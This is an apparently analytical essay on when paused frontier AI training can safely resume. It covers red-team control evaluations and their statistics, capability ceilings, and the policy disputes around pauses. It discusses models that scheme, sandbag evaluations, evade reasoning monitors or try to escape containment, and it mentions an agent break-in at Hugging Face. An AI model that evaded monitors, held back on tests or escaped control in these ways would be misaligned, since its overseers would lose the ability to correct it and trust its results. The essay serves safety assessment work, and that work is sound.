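Miotti defines superintelligence partly as something that no human can control, so it could never pass an honest control evaluation. Greenblatt and Shlegeris agree that safety with vastly superhuman models has to rest on alignment or some method other than control. The two sides disagree about earlier models. Miotti's proposal would allow many of them. So would Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a proposal in Congress that would ban superintelligence permanently but end its pause on other advanced AI once a new regulator had rules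 and a process for reviewing models. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before superintelligence because they don't trust anyone to recognise the last safe step.

Much therefore depends on how fast a model could pass the ceiling. Bensinger and colleagues cite Go as a warning, because AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A control result could go out of date that fast, or faster. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* says language models have developed more gradually than some people feared, and quotes Leike's view that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. The record so far fits that account, but it is weaker evidence about a period in which AI does much of the research.

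Defenders of the control criterion can also point out that most of the people who have to decide can't impose a ban. A company's board can't ban superintelligence in other countries. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and that if the United States paused alone it might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A control criterion is one way to prepare for a world without a global pause, which Scott Alexander, as Zvi summarises him, thinks people should also do because the pause he supports is unlikely.

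Zvi thinks this underrates how much people can achieve by refusing to build the technology. In *Being Against Handoverism* he examines a plan by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who hopes people can stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak says the current path will fail. As Zvi reads him, even a better path would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. That is a serious problem for relying on control through a long series of restarts, though it matters less for a single restart with a fixed ceiling.

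A halt also needs an exit criterion unless it is meant to be permanent. Scher and colleagues would end theirs when people can build superintelligence safely. Finke notes that MIRI's researchers have suggested ending a halt once there is an established consensus on alignment methods. He foresees trouble with relying on a council of experts, because governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or accept more risk than it does. A treaty with no exit condition could remain in force after people had dealt with the danger. None of the treaties Finke reviewed, which include the main nuclear agreements and the Paris Agreement, lists conditions that would end it altogether. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for safe development. That would let states agree to a halt before agreeing on what role control evidence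 should play in ending it.

### Restarting without the hurdle

Scott Kupor is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October 2026 to coordinate AI policy. In a CNBC interview on 12 October, which MeriTalk reported, he warned against a broad slowdown in AI development. He said there was "no magical kill switch" and that adversaries would carry on if the United States slowed down.

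Kupor said that developers must test products before releasing them and tell the government when problems arise. His task force was considering how officials could verify safety claims independently, perhaps with outside auditors. He also expects existing product-liability law to hold companies responsible for harm. But these duties mostly apply at release, and a model suspected of scheming could do damage inside the company long before then.

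His argument has some force against a long pause by one country. If rivals would build equally dangerous models anyway, stopping at home might change who causes a catastrophe without making one less likely. The argument is much weaker against a short test. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A two-week halt like OpenAI's in the summer would use up about a fifteenth of that lead. Ten such halts would use up two-thirds if China never slowed down, so the case for the control criterion depends partly on how long an evaluation takes and how often developers must repeat it.

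A developer that restarts without adequate safeguards to keep up with rivals adds the risk from its own model to the risk it still faces from theirs. Miotti responds to the worry about China by proposing a coalition that bans superintelligence at home and deters others from building it, partly through Western leverage over advanced chips. Rivals could also include a control criterion in an agreement, if each could check the other's results.

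The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a more detailed case for a lighter approach in August 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues focus on companies using AI to automate AI research. They see good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation but are less sure that automation will greatly speed up AI progress or create severe risks. They are also unsure whether the benefits of "pacing" (deliberately slowing frontier development) outweigh its drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly.

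If pacing becomes necessary, one proposal would first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would not have to stop, but policy would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI faster. Since nothing stops completely, nobody has to define a condition for restarting.

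The proposal avoids a pause with no way to end it, but it leaves unclear what a company should do with a model that may already be scheming. A company could move half its researchers to safety work and keep training that model with the other half. The thresholds are also based on how much research AI has automated and how dangerous that is, which is little evidence of whether a particular model's safeguards would hold. A defender of the control criterion could combine the two by adding a control evaluation to what a company must do when it crosses a threshold.

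Fist and colleagues propose five conditions for any intervention, and a control criterion does fairly well on three. It can target only the development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and it need not slow the use of existing AI. Better isolation is also useful even if the model turns out not to scheme, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. The criterion does worse on the other two. If the test is voluntary, careless companies skip it, which puts cautious ones at a disadvantage. Making it compulsory requires an authority to run or judge it, and large companies might use an expensive procedure to keep smaller rivals out.

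### Where the sides part

One disagreement is over what a red team's failure to break the safeguards proves. Leike doubts that anyone can tell when a red team has tried hard enough. Some advocates of control have come close to agreeing with him. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* abandons the idea that an evaluation can mechanically produce a reliable bound on risk, and says that doing so takes many judgement calls. Experiments could narrow this dispute, although they can't count the attacks that no red team thought of. If a second team regularly broke safeguards that a first team had approved, people should trust one team's approval much less.

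The sides also differ over how far a result extends. Shlegeris thinks control probably still reduces the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, while Scher and colleagues would stop far short of them. Developers can test the same safeguards against a series of stronger models to see how quickly the safeguards weaken, which could show whether a ceiling is roughly right for the next model. Learning what would happen with a superintelligence this way would require building one, which supporters of a ban want to prevent.

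Verification depends more on access than on science. Kupor, Miotti and OpenAI disagree about much else, but each accepts some role for checks by outsiders or other states. Finke warns that conditions that are easy to verify tend to reflect the real risk less accurately. A control result is easier to check than a consensus on alignment, but it misses more of what people fear, including the bad research that worries Wentworth. A trial could show whether outside testers can reproduce a company's result, but not whether the company chose the right thing to test.

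The last disagreement is over whether the pause was justified, and a control result would do little to resolve it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and someone who agrees with him has no use for an exit criterion. Someone who shares MIRI's view would reject a restart even after a perfect score. Other evidence could sway both of them. A clear case of a model caught scheming would make the danger much harder to dismiss, and reliable information about rival countries' training would show how much a pause helps those countries. Evidence can't settle how large a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for the benefits of stronger AI, and people who agreed on every other point could still disagree about that.

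## What a failed attack by a red team proves

In a control evaluation, the developer first names the harms it wants to prevent, such as the model gaining access to computers outside the company. It then freezes the safeguards, so that everyone knows which version the result applies to. The red team tries to cause the harms, and a judge records each attempt as successful, caught or neither. An analyst uses these records, which give the number of attempts and successes, to estimate how likely a hostile model would be to succeed during the planned training run. To decide whether to restart training, the developer or a regulator compares the estimate with the risk it is willing to tolerate.

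Whoever sets the tolerated risk should do so before the test, because afterwards they can always pick a level that the result satisfies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power identify hazards and set an acceptable level of risk as the basis for a safety case. A safety case that merely rubber-stamps a decision is called "paper safety" in the field.

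### What a clean record supports

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. If attacks really succeeded 1 per cent of the time, and each attempt were independent of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or 4.9 per cent. A higher success rate would make such a record even less likely. The 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is therefore just under 1 per cent. For n clean attempts, the bound p is the solution of

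(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n when n is large. With 3,000 clean attempts, for example, it is about 0.1 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The 95 per cent is the minimum probability that a test of this length will expose safeguards that are worse than the bound. It is not the probability that the safeguards are good enough, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the test. In a preprint, Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to change someone's mind. A regulator might think a system equally likely to fail 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of the time, and consider approving the worse system 100 times as bad as a needless delay. That regulator would need 915 clean trials before approving the system. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the number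 rises to 9,204.

The bound also applies only to a single attempt, and a training run may give a model many. If the true success rate is 1 per cent, a model that makes 300 real attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. So 300 tests with no successful attack can support a success rate below 1 per cent per attempt and still be compatible with near-certain failure of the controls during the run.

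*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) directly estimates the probability that a system will survive its planned use. If every failure rate is assumed to be equally likely before testing, the chance of surviving m further attempts after n clean tests is about n/(n + m). After 300 clean tests, the safeguards would have only an even chance of surviving another 300 attempts. It would take nearly 30,000 clean tests to raise that chance to 99 per cent. The answer depends on the starting assumption, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates the worst forecast across a collection of such assumptions.

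### When a caught attempt ends the run

A hostile model can't make 300 attempts if people shut it down the first time they catch it. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that it fails and someone detects it. With the remaining chance, 1 − s − d, nothing happens and the model can try again. The chance that it eventually succeeds before anyone catches it is

s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … = s/(s + d)

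With s = 0.01 and d = 0.5, this comes to about 2 per cent, however many times the model tries. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance of success per attempt | If people catch 50% of attempts | If they catch 10% | If they catch 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

Detection greatly reduces how much testing a developer needs. Suppose a regulator will accept a 0.1 per cent chance that a scheming model succeeds during a run. If people catch half of all attempts and stop the model immediately, the chance that any one attempt succeeds (s) must be below about 0.05 per cent, which takes about 6,000 tests without a successful attack to support. If nobody stops the model and it makes 300 attempts, s must be below about 0.0003 per cent, which would take about 900,000 such tests.

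Even six thousand attempts would take one person about 24 years at one a day, so a red team could reach that number only with AI doing most of the attacking. Other industries have the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

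The formula assumes that people stop the model when an alarm is raised. The alarm has to reach someone with the authority to halt the run, who has to believe it and act before the harm is done. If staff act on only one alarm in ten, the effective detection rate falls from 50 to 5 per cent, and the model's chance of success rises from 2 to about 17 per cent. Balesni and colleagues expect most failed attempts to be caught but warn that, under some arrangements, such attempts could go unnoticed for a significant time. They also expect human auditors to become less vigilant during long periods without incidents, and recommend regular simulated attacks to keep them alert.

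Stopping one copy of a model may not be enough either. If 100 copies each make an attempt before anyone responds to the first alarm, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. This is a realistic concern, since the break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents. The halt also has to last, because the model gets another chance if the developer resumes without making a real change.

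A patient model can also repeat an attack until it succeeds or is caught. Which happens first depends on the ratio of s to d, so an attack with only a 0.1 per cent chance of success is dangerous if failed attempts are noticed just as rarely, because the model then has an even chance of succeeding before it is caught. Three hundred clean tests would probably miss such an attack. A red team should therefore report how often people caught each kind of attempt, because an average could hide a few hard-to-notice attacks among many that people easily detect.

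### One flaw that works every time

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but an attack that gets past a safeguard once will often do so again, and one that fails may keep failing until something changes. Repeating a failed attack 300 times therefore provides little more evidence than trying it once.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much dependence between tests matters. In its model, each test result may depend on the one before. At the extreme, all the results are the same, so a system with a 1 per cent chance of failing each test has a 99 per cent chance of passing every test, however many there are. If the tests were independent, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300. For a control evaluation, the extreme case would be a 1 per cent chance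 that the safeguards contain a flaw that every attempt exploits.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, assessors think there is a 5 per cent chance that results are linked in this way. As clean tests accumulate, the lowest confidence consistent with the assessors' beliefs rises at first, then falls towards zero. A very long clean record starts to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures. This is a worst case and doesn't mean that a reasonable assessor must lose confidence. But in some scenarios, according to their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a system with no failures deserves less confidence than one with a few. Similarly, a red team may have never broken any safeguards because it isn't very good at attacking them.

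Kaur's answer is to count campaigns instead of individual attempts. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, learning from each, has completed one trial. A second trial requires another person to start fresh, with no shared information. By this standard, 300 attempts by one team might count as a single trial, and the 3/n bound would be useless.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the team is good at finding flaws. Suppose the chance that the safeguards have a serious flaw starts at 50 per cent. If a team that would find such a flaw 90 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. If the team would find it only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 41 per cent. A second team as good as the first, working independently, could lower the 9 per cent to about 1 per cent if it also found nothing.

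The developer therefore needs to know how good the team is. Kaur recommends a positive control, which in an ordinary test of dangerous capabilities means trying the procedure on a model already known to have the capability. For a control evaluation, the developer could plant flaws in a copy of the safeguards and record how many the team finds. This would take extra time, and it might overstate the team's skill, because the developer can plant only flaws it has thought of. Two teams with the same training may also overlook the same things, so the 1 per cent is optimistic unless the teams are substantially different. Doubts of this size are consistent with the wide margin for error that Greenblatt and Shlegeris allow.

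### What happens to the count after a repair

When a red team succeeds, the developer repairs the flaw and tests again. The repaired safeguards are a new system, which the earlier attempts did not test. Ignoring those attempts and repeating the same test from the beginning may seem strict enough.

Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient. They studied software that had to shut down a nuclear reactor safely on demand. The operator wanted to show with 99 per cent confidence that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed on demand 1,000, Littlewood and Wright's rule would require another 5,635 clean demands after the repair, since an early failure suggests poor software. A failure on the first demand would raise this to 6,634. A failure near the end of the test would require only about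 2,000 further demands, because the long clean record before it would still be evidence of reliability.

A developer can eventually pass by repeating the same test often enough, even if its repairs make no difference. If its safeguards fail on 1 per cent of attempts, each 300-attempt test has about a 5 per cent chance of ending without a successful attack, so the developer has an even chance of passing by the fourteenth test. Littlewood and Wright's approach would require about 473 attempts in total, instead of 300, if one attack succeeded. To apply such a rule, a regulator would need to see every test the developer had run, including those it abandoned.

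The rule gives the developer no credit for the repair. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the flaw contributed to the failure rate. Some flaws matter thousands of times more than others, and the team may have found a minor one. But the rule also ignores the possibility that the repair introduced a worse flaw. Littlewood and Wright concede that this omission makes their method too optimistic and that they have no good way to model it.

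A developer could separate the search for flaws from the final measurement. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues compare tests that seek out failures with tests that imitate normal use, and judge both by how reliable the software is once its developers have fixed every failure found. Red-teaming, which seeks out failures, can improve safeguards quickly, and the October exercise in which OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws is useful in this way. But a count of flaws found and fixed is not a failure rate. To measure what the repairs achieved, a company would have to freeze the safeguards and count every attempt a fresh team made against them. If any attempt succeeded, the company would have to return to repairs, so it would be hard to predict when training could restart.

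Bishop, a software-reliability researcher at City University in London, argues that developers of critical systems such as aircraft electronics can claim more than their tests alone support, because they can also count outside measures that keep a failure from becoming an accident and the correction of faults that appear in use. The reactor's operator could accept a fairly modest target for its software because a simpler backup system stood behind it. An AI developer could make the same argument if it has several safeguards that fail for different reasons. It should be more careful about counting later repairs, because although caught attempts can reveal flaws in time to fix them, a successful one may do irreversible harm.

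### A red team weaker than the model

The developer uses the red team's attacks to estimate how well the safeguards would hold against the model. If the model is better at attacking than the red team, the test underestimates the danger, even if the results are counted perfectly.

Suppose 300 attempts without a success have put s below 1 per cent, and people caught half the attempts. If the model is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt and half as likely to be caught, its chance of eventual success could be as high as 29 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the red team. This assumes that the model uses attacks like the ones in the test. It might think of one that the red team didn't, and a developer can't account for that by multiplying the red team's success rate.

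Balesni and colleagues give four reasons why a red team might nevertheless be the stronger attacker for now:

- It can learn from failed attempts, whereas a model will usually be caught before it can try again.
- It can know things the model does not, such as the company's security procedures.
- It can use tools the model lacks, such as a search engine.
- It can get help from less capable AI systems that the developer trusts.

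These reasons are plausible but depend on the circumstances. A model can also learn from failures that nobody notices, and copies of it might share what they learn. A model that works as a programmer inside the company may know its systems better than an outside red team does, and many models can now use search engines. Each advantage needs to be rechecked as models improve.

Developers can make up for some of the uncertainty by giving the red team advantages the model won't have, such as a full description of the safeguards and months to study them. If the team still fails, there is some safety margin, but its size remains a judgement because nobody can yet measure how much extra ability those months are equivalent to. But safeguards may also fail the test because of an advantage that no real model would have, and the developer then has to strengthen them or argue that the attack was unfair.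 In Balesni and colleagues' procedure, the judge decides that dispute and so must know a great deal about what the model could do.

### A model that holds back

The most obvious way to make a red team as capable as the model is to use the model itself. It can also make thousands of attempts that would take people years. But a scheming model has a reason to fail, because failing would help persuade the developer to resume training with weak safeguards.

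The usual reply, that most models probably aren't scheming and so would do the job honestly, helps less than it seems to, because a control evaluation is meant to estimate the risk if the model is scheming. In that case the red team is scheming too, so its failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, even if everyone agrees that scheming is unlikely. Its successful attacks still count, because a flaw is real whatever the motive of the model that found it.

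Running more attempts doesn't rule out that the model is holding back, because if it decided once to do so, that decision explains all 300 failures. Kaur makes a similar point about models that realise they are being tested. When one policy governs all of a model's answers, collecting more of them can't reveal more about its safety than the policy does.

Developers could try to detect deliberate underperformance, but researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic found this difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of testers tried to identify which of five models were concealing abilities, and classified only one correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance. Their opponents had prepared the models to mislead them, which may have made the task harder than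 it would be with a model that had learned to underperform without anyone intending it.

Removing the underperformance worked better than detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of every model that had been sandbagging. This sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That hardly matters for a control evaluation, because the developer needs the model's best effort and does not need to know why it underperformed.

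It is less clear that the method would work for red-teaming. The models in the experiment had been trained to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms for its own reasons might resist the method more. The tasks also had clear correct answers. A red team looks for unknown attacks, so there may be no correct demonstrations to train on, and demonstrations from other tasks did not restore performance. With so few models and one team of testers, Taylor and colleagues do not estimate how often the method would fail.

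A developer can avoid relying on the suspect model by using people and older models it has better reason to trust, but this red team may again be weaker than the suspect model. Using both kinds of red team seems sensible. The developer would make repairs when the suspect model's attacks succeed and leave its failures out of the count. Most of the attempts in the final calculation would then have to come from slower or weaker attackers, which makes a number like 6,000 harder to reach.

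### Harms missing from the list

A red team tests only the harms it has been asked to cause. Balesni and colleagues assume that the developer has identified every unacceptable outcome. They list seven kinds of threat, including a model deceiving its evaluators, manipulating political leaders or sabotaging military systems, and they say the list is incomplete. Three hundred failed attempts to steal the model's own files are no evidence about the other threats. As Kaur explains, a perfect test result sets no limit on harm in use without an argument connecting the test cases to those that arise in use.

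A developer can cover more harms by listing events that many of them have in common. If the model has to run code without supervision before it can do most of the damage people fear, the developer can ask the red team to achieve just that. Such events may also happen by accident or do no harm, so the safeguards will fail the evaluation more often and the restart will take longer. This approach also misses harms that don't require such an event, such as bad advice to overseers, which a model can give without any access beyond the conversation.

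Balesni and colleagues would also let the red team propose new harms after the model is in use, and the judge could restrict or pause the model while the team tests them. The developer would then have to pay for a red team throughout the run and accept that training may stop again at any time. If the developer has already committed large sums to the restart, the judge will be under pressure to find new proposals unconvincing.

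Feakins and colleagues object more broadly to calling a system safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Throwing birds at the blades to test it is one part of the case for its safety. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to explain why each safeguard should work, including against attacks nobody has tried, and to record those reasons from the start. Those records give a regulator something to examine when the list of harms turns out to be incomplete. But a developer already in a pause can't go back and make its earlier decisions more carefully, and may have to rebuild some safeguards before it can explain them.

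## How far the result holds as models grow more capable

Resumed training is meant to make a model better at programming, planning and finding flaws in software. Some of those skills would help it defeat the safeguards, and it will acquire them during the run, long before anyone decides whether to release it. The developer therefore has to say how much more capable the model can become before the old control result no longer applies.

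### Setting a ceiling

Suppose a single score could measure how good an attacker is at defeating a company's safeguards. The red team, with its tools and inside knowledge, scores 100, and the safeguards hold against it. The paused model scores 70. Letting it train all the way to 100 would be careless, because its true ability may be higher than its score. The measurement may be off by 3 points, the model may have held back another 4, and it may gain 3 more before anyone measures it again. Subtracting these 10 points from the red team's score puts the capability ceiling at 90. The 10 points are the safety margin, and the 20 points between 70 and 90 are the training that the result can support. In general:

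ceiling = red team's ability − (measurement error + hidden ability + growth between measurements)

The second allowance depends on the same suspicion that caused the pause. If the developer thinks the model could be hiding 24 points instead of 4, the margin grows to 30 and the ceiling drops to 70, which the model has already reached. Training would have to stay paused even though the red team never broke the safeguards.

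No single score captures every skill that matters to the safeguards. A red team may know the company's network far better than the model does but find software flaws much more slowly, and a single score would not show that weakness. More realistically, a developer would set a ceiling for each of these skills and stop training when the model reached any of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a rule that looks similar to a capability ceiling. If a model reaches the Critical level in a dangerous capability during development, the company requires safeguards at that stage, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company has to add protection at that threshold, whereas a capability ceiling marks the point beyond which the evidence for the existing protection no longer applies. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) come closer to a ceiling in *How to evaluate control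 measures for AI agents?*, where they propose that a control evaluation should have to show more as the model's measured capability rises.

### Measuring where a model stands

Google DeepMind has tried to measure the relevant skills directly. In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that models of the Gemini 2.5 generation were unable to scheme, based on five tests of stealth (the ability to get round oversight) and eleven of situational awareness (the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings and to use the conclusions). They regarded both skills as prerequisites for successful scheming, and so concluded that a model that failed the tests would almost certainly be unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the frontier models they tested showed a worrying level of either skill.

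As long as a model fails these tests, its developer can argue that it can't scheme effectively. Once it starts to pass, the developer loses that argument but doesn't learn how much stronger the model has become or whether it could get past a particular company's monitors. The tests can therefore help show when a developer needs a control result, but they are less help in deciding when that result no longer holds.

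Google DeepMind has gradually given the tests a more formal role. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, described its misalignment levels as exploratory and did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Version 3.1, which Google DeepMind dates to 17 April 2026, includes a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness.

Public results for 2026 models are limited. According to Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in the part of its framework that covers AI research and misalignment, but judged the new model too inconsistent to reach the framework's level. Google published no details. Inconsistency is only modestly reassuring, because a model that succeeds at a task one time in five can try again if nobody notices the failures.

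Google was more forthcoming about Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026 and described in a 217-page safety report. Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model recognises tests much more often than earlier ones did, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. He also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then does worse on hard tasks. That drop in performance could help define the capability level beyond which such monitoring stops providing evidence of safety. A monitor that reads the reasoning has a chance to catch a difficult attack as long as the model needs to reason visibly to carry it out, so the limit is roughly the point where the model no longer needs to.

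OpenAI has also treated the ability to defeat safeguards as separate from ordinary skill. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced evaluations. The company already had mature threat models and evaluations for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

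Even in those better-studied areas, testers can disagree about whether a model has improved. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi reports that OpenAI's own biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. On cybersecurity, AISI placed the model at the frontier, but the testing company Irregular saw no improvement over its predecessor. Zvi suspects that the model recognized it was being evaluated in the biological tests and held back, though the groups may also have tested different things. Either way, a margin smaller than the disagreement between competent testers would be hard to defend.

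In 2024, researchers at Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developer could no longer rule out that it was able to sandbag tests or undermine monitoring. When told to, GPT-6 Astra can sandbag tests and sometimes undermine monitoring. Allowing for hidden ability is therefore now a practical matter, though how much to allow is still guesswork.

In December 2026, OpenAI described fixed tests as a way to compare generations of models on known problems. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's post, reports that the company also uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour, but that what they find depends on their methods, access and resources. Contrary to the usual fear, OpenAI found that models that reasoned more about how people would grade them heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. This result concerns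 behaviour, whereas a developer setting a ceiling needs to know about ability, but it shows that recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is.

### How quickly a margin shrinks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the clearest public figures for a skill that bears on containment. The institute estimates the longest cybersecurity task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether these two models represent a new, faster trend.

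A doubling time can be turned into a lifetime for a safety margin. Suppose the red team can handle tasks m times as long as the model can, and the red team doesn't improve. The model catches up after

doubling time × log₂ m

which gives the following lifetimes. The last column is a hypothetical faster pace.

| How far the red team is ahead | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
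|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 16 months | 10 months |

A developer who set a fourfold margin in November 2025 would have expected it to last until early 2027. By February 2026, the developer would have expected the same margin to run out that summer. Widening the margin has limited benefit because each further doubling of the red team's lead adds only the same number of months. A red team that keeps improving, for example by using newer models itself, can make the margin last longer.

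The figures are uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and leaving out any one model puts the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks also cover only some of the skills an attacker needs, and the institute's larger exercises use small, undefended networks. Neither the tasks nor the exercises measure how well a model would do against a company that is watching it.

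In another respect the estimates are too low. To keep results comparable, AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per task. It allowed up to 100 million in its network exercises, and it thinks performance would probably have kept improving beyond that. The same model can therefore become a stronger attacker without more training if someone lets it use more tokens. A ceiling has to include the token budget and tools used to get the score, and the developer has to keep the model within them during the run.

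AISI's current tasks are also becoming too easy to measure how capable new models are. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks even with the token limit, and without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a task length. A developer can't enforce a capability ceiling set above what its tests can measure. AISI is building harder tests, including some with active defences, but for a while evaluators may be able to say only that a model's capability is above the measurable range.

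Stronger models can also find weaknesses that were in the containment before any agent was capable enough to exploit them. One of the flaws OpenAI's agents discovered before the October restart was in Brotli, a widely used third-party data compression tool that the containment depended on. The Straits Times reported that Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

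### When the monitoring gets weaker

A safety margin can also shrink because the safeguards get worse. Monitoring depends partly on a model's written reasoning, and training can change that reasoning even if the monitor stays the same.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor could less reliably detect bad behaviour from its reasoning and actions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card calls this "a substantial decrease". Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. The trade publication Forkast puts Astra's score for controlling its own reasoning at 60.9 per cent, against 16.1 per cent for its predecessor.

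OpenAI notes that the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which people instructed it to, and that in the company's alignment tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign that the model was concealing its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The safeguard can still show less than it did before, although a model with good aims might never take advantage of that. A control evaluation must account for the full decline because it assumes the model has bad aims.

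OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at evading reasoning monitors in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's reasoning monitors have lost their value where it matters most, or soon will. But he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can, for now, catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

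If a run ends at the first caught attempt, a scheming model's chance of succeeding before it is caught is s/(s + d), where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and d is the chance that people catch it. With s at 1 per cent and d at 50 per cent, the model has about a 2 per cent chance of success. If further training halves d, that chance rises to nearly 4 per cent, although the model is no better at attacking. If s also doubles, the chance is about 7 per cent.

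An exit criterion therefore needs a minimum standard for monitoring as well as a limit on the model's capability. The developer could regularly insert known bad actions into the record and stop training when monitors caught too few of them. It could also try to prevent monitoring from getting worse. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's September guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. This removes one cause of the decline in monitoring, but others may remain.

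### Giving a result an expiry date

The simplest way to express a ceiling is in points on a general index of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best model's score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If a regulator trusts a control result until a model has gained 5 points, then at that pace the result lasts

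5 ÷ 15 × 12 = 4 months

If the evaluation takes six weeks and frontier models keep improving meanwhile, only about two and a half of the four months remain when the report is ready. A developer that has stopped training doesn't lose those weeks, because its model isn't improving, but the model may gain points faster than average once training restarts. A run that adds 8 points in ten weeks at a steady rate would use up the 5 points in just over six weeks. The result's expiry should therefore depend on the model's measured gain, with four months as a rough guide for planning.

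A general index is also a poor proxy for the ability to defeat safeguards. Zvi points out that GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly level on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, yet only Astra reached the company's High level for AI self-improvement, and several other tests showed substantial differences between them. A regulator relying on the index would have treated the two as almost interchangeable, even though the larger model might have been able to interfere with research in ways the smaller one couldn't.

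The index can also rise when a model has not become any harder to contain. A model may gain points by learning more chemistry or writing better legal summaries, and the developer would then have to repeat an expensive test for little reason. An average of benchmark scores also leaves out the readability of a model's reasoning, which fell sharply between two OpenAI models while their alignment scores improved.

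The index still has some use as a backstop because it is easy to calculate and outsiders can check it against other models. A developer could set its main ceilings on cybersecurity, stealth and the other skills that matter, then agree to retest after a 5-point gain on the index even if none of those ceilings had been reached. This would catch some improvements that the specific tests missed. It would be a mistake to dismiss a large gain in a dangerous skill because the index had risen only slightly.

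### Resuming in stages

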